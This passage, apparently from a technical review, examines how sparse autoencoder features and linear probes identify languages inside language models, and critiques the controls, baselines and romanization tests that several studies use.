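Andrylie and colleagues applied SAE-LAPE to 15 languages, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. They used SAEs for the feed-forward outputs of all 16 layers, with about 131,000 features per layer. They selected features using text from FLORES+ and two other multilingual datasets. Of the roughly two million features, 540 were specific to one language, and most of those were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

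One classifier identifies the language of a text by counting how many times each language's SAE features are active, over all tokens and layers, and choosing the language with the highest count. It has no trained weights. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored slightly below fastText, a widely used classifier that reads the text itself, on WiLI-2018, a separate benchmark. The same counting method did poorly when applied to language-specific neurons.

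They also ran the test on two Gemma 2 models. The last column of this table averages their recall figures over the 14 languages other than English. (Recall is the share of texts in a language that the classifier identifies correctly.)

| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall on English | Mean recall on the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | 0.924 | 0.098 | 0.983 |
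| Neurons, Gemma 2 2B | 0.898 | 0.016 | 0.961 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.982 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 0.922 | 0.096 | 0.981 |

The SAE features identify other languages as accurately as fastText, but they fail almost completely on English. On the 9B model, they identified no English texts. The 9B classifier labelled many of these texts Turkish, and more than half of all the texts it labelled Turkish were in another language.

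Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the counting rule is the cause. English had the fewest language-specific features of the 15 languages in both Gemma models, so it rarely gets the highest count. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which doesn't limit how many features can be active on a token, so a language with many features can get a high count even when those features are only weakly active. Both the model and its SAEs were trained mostly on English, and English features may be too narrow to pass the 10% filter. Some information about English may also have ended up in the SAE's constant vector, as the hedging experiments suggest.

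The same bias appeared when the Llama classifier labelled a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja as Russian. The sentence gives her full name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and one of the Russian features was active on both versions. This feature seems to respond to Russian names as well as the Russian language. The classifier also had 26 Russian features and only 13 German ones.

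A probe trained on the same features could give English a higher weight, which might correct much of this. Andrylie and colleagues compared their classifier with fastText and neurons, but not with a linear probe on the same activations. Their results therefore show that SAE features contain a lot of language information, but not how much of the activations' language information the SAE lost.

### A census of features in Tiny Aya

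*Inside Tiny Aya* classifies every feature in an SAE to measure how many are about language. The SAE has 16,384 features and covers the 28th of 36 layers in Tiny Aya Global, an open model with 3.35 billion parameters that supports more than 70 languages. The test text was about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in each of 61 languages.

About 76% of the features were universal, meaning they were active across many languages and scripts. About 6% were specific to one script and 1.4% to one language, and 16% were mixed. Script-specific features outnumbered language-specific ones by about four to one.

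The 1.4% comes from 226 features, and their assignment to languages depends strongly on the classification rule. A feature counted as language-specific if at least 60% of its activity was in one language. At first, 752 of the 941 features that met this threshold were Irish. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so Irish dominated the activity of many features that had little to do with Irish in particular. Cohere Labs corrected for this by giving each language the same total activity. Irish still had 93 of the 226 remaining features, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

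The rule also measures only how exclusive a feature is to one language. One of the language-specific features detects the Javanese relative pronoun "sing". Such a feature can be specific to Javanese but inactive on most Javanese words, and SAE-LAPE would probably exclude it because it requires a feature to be active in 98% of examples. A language with no feature of its own may still be easy to identify from a combination of shared features. The census is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a probe could read language from the same SAE.

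The post's other stated limits are that it covers only one layer and one training run and uses fixed thresholds. About 140 features were active per token, more than twice the 64 used in training, which may inflate the universal share. The post is also a community post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that a large majority of features are shared.

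### SAE features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues directly compared SAE probes with other classifiers, which the language studies did not do, but they used general classification tasks. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probe selects the 16 or 128 features whose mean strength differs most between the two classes, then trains a logistic classifier on those features. The other classifiers used the original activations and included ordinary logistic probes and more flexible methods such as small neural networks.

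Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improves results. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score and only then looked at its test score, because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have made SAEs look better than they are. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

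SAEs might be expected to help more when the training data are poor, because their directions do not depend on the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the data.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.

SAE probes produced no average improvement in any of these conditions. The test with wrong labels compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because noisy validation labels were not a reliable basis for choosing between methods.

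They also changed the kind of text between training and testing on eight datasets, and the ordinary probe generalized better than the SAE probe. In three of the eight, the change was to another language. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so it was closer to a feature for the English words than for living rooms. Removing the features that seemed least relevant to the task raised the SAE probe's AUC by only 0.024.

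SAE features had one advantage when labels were wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 examples from a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong. On the mislabelled examples, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe on 128 features did, and that probe did better than logistic regression on the original activations. This fits the idea that directions fixed before the labels are used are less likely to reproduce labelling mistakes. However, logistic regression could also be used to find many of the mislabelled sentences.

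Much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes came from using more tokens. An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token. They then added to the baselines an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

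### Later replies

Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE classifiers on Gemma models beat probes on the last token's activation. Both that study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues tried combining several tokens, so combining tokens cannot by itself explain why their results differ. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a fair explanation would require both studies to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE, and the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

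*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) accepts that linear probes do better than SAEs on unfamiliar data but argues against abandoning sparse features. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the directions of different concepts must overlap. A probe can then work on the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on new combinations. For example, the directions for "legal" and "medical" might add up to roughly the direction for "French". A probe for French trained on texts with one topic each would be accurate on such texts, but it could mistake an English text about medical law for French.

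The paper proposes keeping a sparse dictionary but replacing the SAE's encoder with a separate optimization for each activation. In experiments on artificial data, this method recovered the true features where SAEs did not. On real language models, the paper tests only whether the method remains practical and has some benefit. Its argument is a reason to test language probes on new combinations of language and subject, such as French legal texts when all the legal texts in training were English.

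### Why near-perfect scores cannot rank the methods

High accuracy on new text shows that an activation contains information about the language in a form the classifier can use. For an SAE, it also shows that the dictionary kept enough of this information. Low accuracy, such as that for English in the Gemma experiments, is harder to interpret because the features, the selection score or the counting rule could each cause it.

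When several methods are nearly perfect, we can learn little about them from their remaining errors. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE features, the neurons and fastText had identical precision and recall for Thai. No other language in the test uses the Thai script, so checking for a single Thai letter would probably have worked about as well. Recall for Portuguese was between 0.934 and 0.940 for all five classifiers in the table. If they all missed the same texts, those texts may be mislabelled or contain several languages, which a better method would not fix.

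Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on 500 texts, so a gap between 99.0% and 99.4% could easily disappear on another sample. Harder tests, such as those with closely related languages, romanized text or very short inputs, are more likely to show a difference between the methods.

Even a reliable difference in accuracy would not show which method had found the variable the model uses. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, the more accurate classifier relied partly on a coordinate the model ignored.

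## Controls for chance: random labels, untrained models and retrained dictionaries

Controls estimate how much of a result would appear even if the model had learned nothing about language. A probe may score 99% because the model separates French from English, or because the probe itself memorized which words are French. A search through 262,000 SAE features will also find some that track French by chance.

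### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They give each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) a random label, which every occurrence of the word keeps, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Nothing about a word predicts its random label, so the probe has to recognize the word from its activation and memorize the label that goes with it. They call this a control task and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

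selectivity = real accuracy − control accuracy

Suppose a linear probe labels single tokens as French or English and gets 98% right. The control task replaces these labels with a coin toss for each word type. If 90% of the test tokens belong to word types that also occur in the training text, perfect memorization would score 95%, because it would get all of those tokens right and half of the rest by guessing. If the probe scores 75% on the control task, its selectivity is 23 percentage points. A small neural network might also get 98% on the languages but 94% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4 points. The network can memorize almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 98% is weaker evidence that the activations distinguish the languages.

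Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they probed ELMo, an older text encoder, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Choosing the layer where a language probe is most accurate could similarly favour the one where words are easiest to recognize.

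The control task assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Activations contain word identity, and some probes get more help from it than others. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and this probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

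Researchers can also tie the random labels to a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from different points in a chain of reasoning, where position alone helps predict the label. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that still beats chance can only be using position.

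A language study could do the same with script. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, so shuffling their labels among Devanagari texts would leave script as the only clue. Any accuracy the real probe has beyond that of a probe trained on the shuffled labels must come from something other than script.

### Word types already reveal the language

A word's language usually doesn't depend on its context, whereas its part of speech often does ("walk" can be a noun or a verb). Some words belong to two languages, such as "chat", which is also French for "cat", but a list of common words is enough to identify the language of most sentences. A language probe can therefore be highly selective and still reveal little about what the model's layers do, because the model may store similar vectors for French words in its token embeddings, which it looks up before the first layer runs.

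A probe trained on the token embeddings is a more informative baseline. If it gets 98% and a probe at layer 20 gets 99%, the layers in between have added at most one point of accuracy.

An untrained model is a stricter baseline because its random weights contain no knowledge of any language. Its activations still identify the tokens, however, and a linear probe can memorize many of them. A linear classifier can usually fit random labels on up to about twice as many random points as there are dimensions, or about 5,000 tokens for 2,560-dimensional activations. A few thousand common tokens make up most of the running text in two languages, so the probe could memorize the language of most tokens in that text.

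Averaging activations over a sentence makes this even easier. The probe's score for the average activation is the average of its scores for the tokens, which works much like a majority vote. If each token gave the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 21 tokens would be right about 97% of the time. The fastText classifier similarly averages vectors for words and word fragments, and it beat the SAE features in Andrylie and colleagues' test without using a language model.

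Testing on new words removes much of this advantage. In an untrained model, the random vector for a French word the probe has never seen has no relation to the vectors for other French words, while a trained model may have placed it near them. Small training sets have a similar effect. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that reducing the training data helped distinguish trained models from random ones.

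### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on several open Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept Pythia's token embeddings and others randomized those too. In a separate noise condition, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the inputs for two occurrences of the same word were unrelated.

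They rated the features by automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "terms related to economic development". A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the feature. An accurate description gets a high AUC.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves behind these scores overlapped for trained and randomized weights, while the noise condition was close to chance. The randomized versions of the smallest models did relatively poorly, but the gap was smaller in larger models. A high average rating therefore doesn't show that the SAE found anything the model learned.

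The features themselves did differ between the trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in the randomized models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from training, and they tested only one model family.

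Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the rating method. They said single-token features get high ratings in any model because "active on this word" is the easiest description to write and check. They also noted that Anthropic had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and found single-token features such as "span" and "nature", but could not make sense of most of the others. One commenter had found a feature for position in the text and argued that an SAE on a random transformer would not contain one. Another was unsurprised by the result, arguing that SAEs learn features of the data and not of the model.

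These replies support SAEs but not the ratings. Single-token features are a particular problem when looking for language features. A feature for the token "und" is active almost only in German, even in an untrained model, and "German word for 'and'" describes it accurately. The filter in SAE-LAPE helps because few single tokens make up more than 10% of a language's text. It could still fail for a language whose letters the tokenizer splits into bytes. Every Thai letter begins with one of two byte pairs, so a feature for one of these pairs could be active throughout a Thai text even if the model hasn't learned any Thai.

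Automated descriptions can also be wrong. Cohere Labs found a feature in Tiny Aya that was labelled as Japanese politeness but activated most strongly on a Tamil token.

### Random dictionaries

A researcher can randomize part of the SAE instead of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two controls challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. Randomizing the model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned, while randomizing part of the SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned.

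In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Frozen-decoder SAEs keep their random feature directions throughout training, and frozen-encoder SAEs keep the random directions that determine when each feature is active. Soft-frozen-decoder SAEs can adjust their feature directions, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

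The scores below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time. The probes use the one or five features whose mean strengths best separate two classes. In one example of the editing test, features of "Paris" are replaced with features of "Tokyo" to check whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing its other attributes.

| SAE | Variance explained | One-feature probe | Five-feature probe | Editing |
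|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones and that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

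The full table does not support the claim that restricted SAEs match ordinary ones. The headline comparison takes the best restricted SAE for each test, and no single restricted SAE is close to the ordinary SAE on every test. Across three random seeds per setting, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-feature probe and 20 of 30 on editing. Outside layer 12 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, so that test could hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones.

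The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a lot about French. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control. Its features were almost as good as ordinary ones for one-feature probes but much worse for editing. This makes sense if the trained encoder can learn to detect French even though the direction the feature writes is arbitrary, and so may be poor for changing the output to French.

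Language identification was one of the probing tasks, but the published scores average it with others such as sentiment and news topic, so they don't show how well a random dictionary works for language identification alone.

Some of the similarity may also come from unreliable tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits the standard SAE test suite by repeating its tests on the same SAE with new random seeds and by using artificial data with known features. He recommends dropping two of its metrics and finds that the others have problems with noise and with telling SAEs apart. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

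### Picking the best of thousands of features

Suppose no feature in a dictionary is related to French, and each feature's score on a text sample is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score would be about 4 among 16,384 independent features and about 4.6 among 262,144. Either score would look like overwhelming evidence if a researcher had tested only that feature. At the usual 1-in-1,000 threshold, about 262 unrelated features would pass in the larger dictionary. Searching several layers and languages adds more comparisons. Andrylie and colleagues' two million features and 15 languages give about 30 million feature-language pairs.

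Testing features on text that wasn't used to select them protects against this kind of luck, because a feature that scored highest through sampling noise is unlikely to do so again. Andrylie and colleagues' test on WiLI-2018 used such text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* builds its language vectors from one part of FLORES-200 and evaluates them on another.

A permutation test can show how high the best score would be by chance. With parallel text, the researcher swaps the French and English labels at random within each pair of translations, recomputes every feature's score, and records the highest. After 1,000 repetitions, a real French feature should beat at least 950 of those maximum scores. Features for well-represented languages probably pass easily, since Deng and colleagues found that the top features scored far above the rest. The test matters more for languages with little text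 or weak features.

A random direction can also happen to point partly toward French, and testing on new text does not rule this out. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any chosen direction has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.09. Suppose the average French and English activations lie 20 standard deviations of noise apart, with equal noise in every direction. A typical random direction then classifies the language correctly about 58% of the time, but the closest one is right about 82% of the time. It will do equally well on new text because its alignment with the difference between French and English is real, even though it arose by chance.

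The right comparison for a trained SAE's best feature is the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size, chosen by the same rule. The researcher measures how much better the SAE's feature does on new text. A supervised probe doesn't require this search through features.

### Training the SAE again with another seed

An SAE begins training from random numbers set by a seed. If a French feature appears with only one seed, it may reflect that training run more than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report this dependence on the seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

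To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually match each feature in one with the most similar direction in the other, but some similarity will appear by chance. In two random dictionaries with 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, a feature's best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.35. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. It found that when training used limited computation, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

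Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Its feature directions still had similarities of around 0.8 to their random starting points. This suggests that two SAEs with different starting points could learn to rebuild activations well early on without learning the same features.

Cohere Labs trained separate SAEs on four regional variants of Tiny Aya and found 197 to 233 language-specific features in each. The dictionaries were not aligned, so these similar counts are not evidence that the same features recur across them. A German feature in one may not correspond to a German feature in another.

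An average recurrence rate could be low even if every dictionary contained the same French feature, so recurrence needs to be measured separately for language features. Features for common languages may recur more than most. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, and the recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. A feature that is active on most French tokens would be frequent if the training text contained plenty of French, but a Yoruba feature would be rare in a mainly English corpus. This is only indirect evidence, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike languages.

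A direct test would be to train several SAEs on the same activations, use the same text to select the best French feature from each, and compare the features' directions and their activity on new text. Comparing activity would also help when one SAE splits French into two features. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, even finding the same feature in every SAE would not settle what it means.

### Languages that the SAE barely saw

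The SAE and the model have separate training data. A model can handle Yoruba well even if its SAE was trained on almost no Yoruba, so the lack of a Yoruba feature in the SAE is not evidence that the model lacks a Yoruba representation.

The training loss gives rare languages little weight because it averages over tokens. Suppose a Yoruba feature would reduce the squared error by 1 on each Yoruba token, but only one training token in 10,000 is Yoruba. The feature would then reduce the average error by 0.0001. A feature for English legal phrases that reduces the error by 0.1 on one token in 100 would reduce the average by 0.001, ten times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, keeping the legal feature gives the lower loss.

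Cohere Labs' SAEs are an extreme case because their training text included no Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu. Cohere Labs says that the SAEs therefore cannot represent these languages. Shared features may still reconstruct part of the activations for these languages, but nothing in training would have led the SAEs to learn a feature specific to any of them. The Tiny Aya variant for Africa and West Asia did not have more features dedicated to its region's languages, but we can't conclude much from that because six of the main African languages were missing from the SAE training text.

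*Multilingual Steering by Design* makes a more controlled comparison by training English-only and multilingual SAEs with the same architecture and settings on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The multilingual SAEs produced better steering vectors for Gemma on every reported measure. For Llama the gains were smaller, and accuracy in producing the intended language was only competitive. The paper argues that English-only SAEs represent rare language features weakly or lose them entirely. The steering results fit this explanation, but they don't by themselves identify which features an English-only dictionary lacks.

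To help check for such losses, a researcher can train one linear probe on the original activations h and another on the SAE's reconstructions ĥ, using the same sentences. If the first identifies Yoruba 99% of the time and the second only 70%, the SAE has probably lost much of the Yoruba information. Average reconstruction quality could hide this loss, because the average can be excellent on a corpus with little Yoruba even if the SAE reconstructs Yoruba badly. A few thousand labelled Yoruba sentences may be enough for the probes, whereas retraining the SAE could take hundreds of millions of tokens.

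## Tests that change the script, word order or surrounding language

If all the Hindi in a training set is in Devanagari and all the English is in Latin letters, a detector of Hindi and a detector of Devanagari get the same score. Random labels and new test sentences don't reveal the problem, because the difference between the scripts is real. A researcher needs text that pairs language and script in other ways. This table shows how four ideal detectors would respond.

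| Text | Hindi detector | Devanagari detector | English detector | Latin-script detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Romanized Hindi | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| English | inactive | inactive | active | active |
| Spanish | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

Testing on romanized Hindi distinguishes the first two detectors, and testing on Spanish distinguishes the last two. But romanization also replaces nearly every token, so a feature that detects a few dozen common Devanagari words would also be inactive on romanized Hindi. The romanization test alone therefore cannot distinguish a script detector from a word detector.

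For difference in means, romanized text makes it possible to split the direction into two parts:

Δ = (native Hindi − romanized Hindi) + (romanized Hindi − English)

Each term is the mean activation on that kind of text. The first bracket changes only the script, and the second changes only the language. Suppose the brackets are perpendicular, with lengths 8 and 3. Romanized Hindi then lies only 9/73, or 12%, of the way from English to native Hindi along Δ. A classifier with its boundary halfway would label it English, even though the second bracket gives a direction that separates the two languages.

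An easy way to make a probe rely less on script is to add romanized Hindi to its training data, since script alone then no longer separates the classes. With an SAE, the researcher can only look for a feature that is active on Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin script.

### Romanizing the text

Verma and colleagues looked for such features and neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a rule-based program to romanize FLORES+ sentences in 11 languages, nine of which normally use a non-Latin script, and made one version with diacritics and one without. For each version they made a new list of language-specific units, using LAPE for neurons and SAE-LAPE for features. A unit that represents Hindi regardless of script should appear on every Hindi list.

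The lists for native and romanized text typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one) below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Spanish scored higher, as expected for a language that already uses Latin letters. The romanized lists shared almost no units with the English list, so the models do not simply treat romanized Hindi as English. Removing diacritics alone changed much of a list.

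The two scripts use different tokens, so their activations differ at the input, but later layers could still make them more similar. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neuron overlap between the scripts rose to about 0.3 around the ninth of 16 layers, while the SAE feature overlap stayed low throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, both overlaps rose in the middle layers but stayed far from complete.

Verma and colleagues call the native and romanized sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of this range. Two lists of 100 units with a similarity of 0.3 share 46 units. The average similarity was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which would be about 20 and 40 shared units for lists of this size.

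A unit can also leave a list with little or no change in its response to the language. A feature active on 12% of native-script Hindi tokens and 9% of romanized ones would pass SAE-LAPE's 10% filter only on native text. The scores also depend on the text in the other languages. Romanization leaves English text essentially unchanged, yet some English neurons appeared only on the native list, probably because the other languages' text had changed. A more direct test would select Hindi features on native text and measure their activity on romanized Hindi.

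Another possible explanation is that the models cannot process romanized text well. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate native-script and romanized sentences into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference.

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
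|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They argue that these scores rule out a lack of training on romanized text as the cause. This is convincing for Russian, which the larger models translate almost equally well from either script and for which the separation reportedly persists, but not for Japanese, because the models seem to understand very little of the romanized text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also shared more units across scripts than the 1-billion-parameter one, and was much better at reading romanized Hindi (0.42 against 0.14). The models' difficulty reading romanized text may therefore account for part of the separation.

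Languages can share units for reasons other than a common script. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compared LAPE neurons across languages in SeaLLMs3 7B. Chinese and Japanese shared neurons, which script could explain, and so did the closely related Indonesian and Malay. But Vietnamese overlapped moderately with Thai, which a common script can't explain because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and Thai does not.

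### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the words of a sentence keeps its script and nearly all of its tokens but destroys the grammar. Verma and colleagues shuffled about 1,000 examples from each of three multilingual datasets and selected the units again. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic, the lists of units selected from the original and shuffled text often had a similarity above 0.7. In Llama-3.2-1B, the selected SAE features were less stable for several Latin-script languages, while the selected neurons were largely stable in all languages. The selections in the larger models were also stable.

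Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally have no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would barely alter them. But Korean and Russian, which do have spaces, were also stable.

The result suggests that most of these units don't depend on word order. It does not favour script over language, because a shuffled French sentence is still recognisably French. Detectors of French, of Latin letters and of common French words would all still respond to it.

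Some SAE features were less stable after shuffling, which is harder to interpret. These features may respond to short phrases that shuffling breaks up, or may be close to a selection threshold. Average activity rates and entropies hardly changed.

### Probing for properties of languages

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the units carry information about how languages are related. For each neuron or SAE feature, they fitted a linear regression to predict a property of each language from the unit's mean activation on it, then tested the regression on languages left out of the fit. The properties came from the lang2vec database, which describes languages by family, grammar and sound system, among other properties.

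Units on both the native and romanized lists predicted the properties best, which suggests that the minority of units shared across scripts carry more information about the language itself. In the shuffling test, neurons predicted the properties about equally well whether or not they appeared on both lists, and SAE features found in only one condition did better than those found in both. Language family could be predicted from early layers, while properties of the sound system could be predicted mainly from the deepest ones.

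These probes used only eleven languages, divided into five test groups of two or three, so individual scores are noisy. Script also predicts part of the family tree here, since Russian and Bulgarian are both Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, and Hindi and Marathi are both Indo-Aryan languages written in Devanagari.

### Changing the neurons

Verma and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these units by changing the neurons in all layers at once. They did not do this for SAE features, so the results do not show whether the model uses the script-bound features.

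In the first experiment, they replaced each Hindi neuron's activation with its average on English, and each English neuron's with its average on Hindi. They compared neurons on only the native list with neurons on both lists. The table gives the change in perplexity as a ratio, so 2 means that perplexity doubled. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

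| Text and neurons changed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native list only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, both lists | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, native list only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, both lists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The native-only neurons had large effects, but not always in the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity on Hindi fell by more than two thirds because the model often switched to fluent English. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose almost eightfold, which Verma and colleagues attribute to switches into other languages such as Bengali. Neurons on both lists had little effect in the two Llama models, but in Gemma-2-2B the Hindi neurons on both lists had a larger effect than the native-only ones.

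The second experiment zeroed neurons from the shuffling test's lists. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that survived shuffling raised perplexity by a factor of 2.79 in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.35 in Llama-3-8B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed it by 6% or less. Zeroing the Hindi neurons also made Latin letters appear inside Devanagari words. For example, the Hindi word for "tenants", किरायेदारों, became किरायedarों. Zeroing random neurons did not have this effect, so the Hindi neurons probably help the model keep to one script.

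The perplexity figures are less trustworthy than these examples. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random neurons changed perplexity by factors ranging from 0.15 to 3.15, so the targeted effects hardly stand out. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing the native-only English neurons multiplied perplexity by 1.50 and added 1,177 to it, which implies a starting value of more than 2,000, though a working model of this size would normally have a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English.

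Verma and colleagues conclude in their main text that units unaffected by surface changes matter most for generation. In their appendix, they conclude instead that script-related neurons matter most and that neurons unaffected by romanization matter little. The Llama results fit the appendix better, because a neuron can be unaffected by word shuffling and still depend entirely on the script.

### Serbian in two scripts

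Serbian has a standard spelling in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, unlike romanized Hindi. People use both alphabets in everyday life, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used this to test SAE features in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The dataset has 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. For each sentence, Karne recorded which of 65,536 SAE features were active on the last token, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. The table averages over layers and, where relevant, over the two scripts.

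| Sentences compared | 270M model | 27B model | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Features for the same sentence in two scripts had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Karne concludes that the features depend more on meaning than on spelling, and notes that changing the script altered them less than paraphrasing did, except in the smallest model, where it altered them more.

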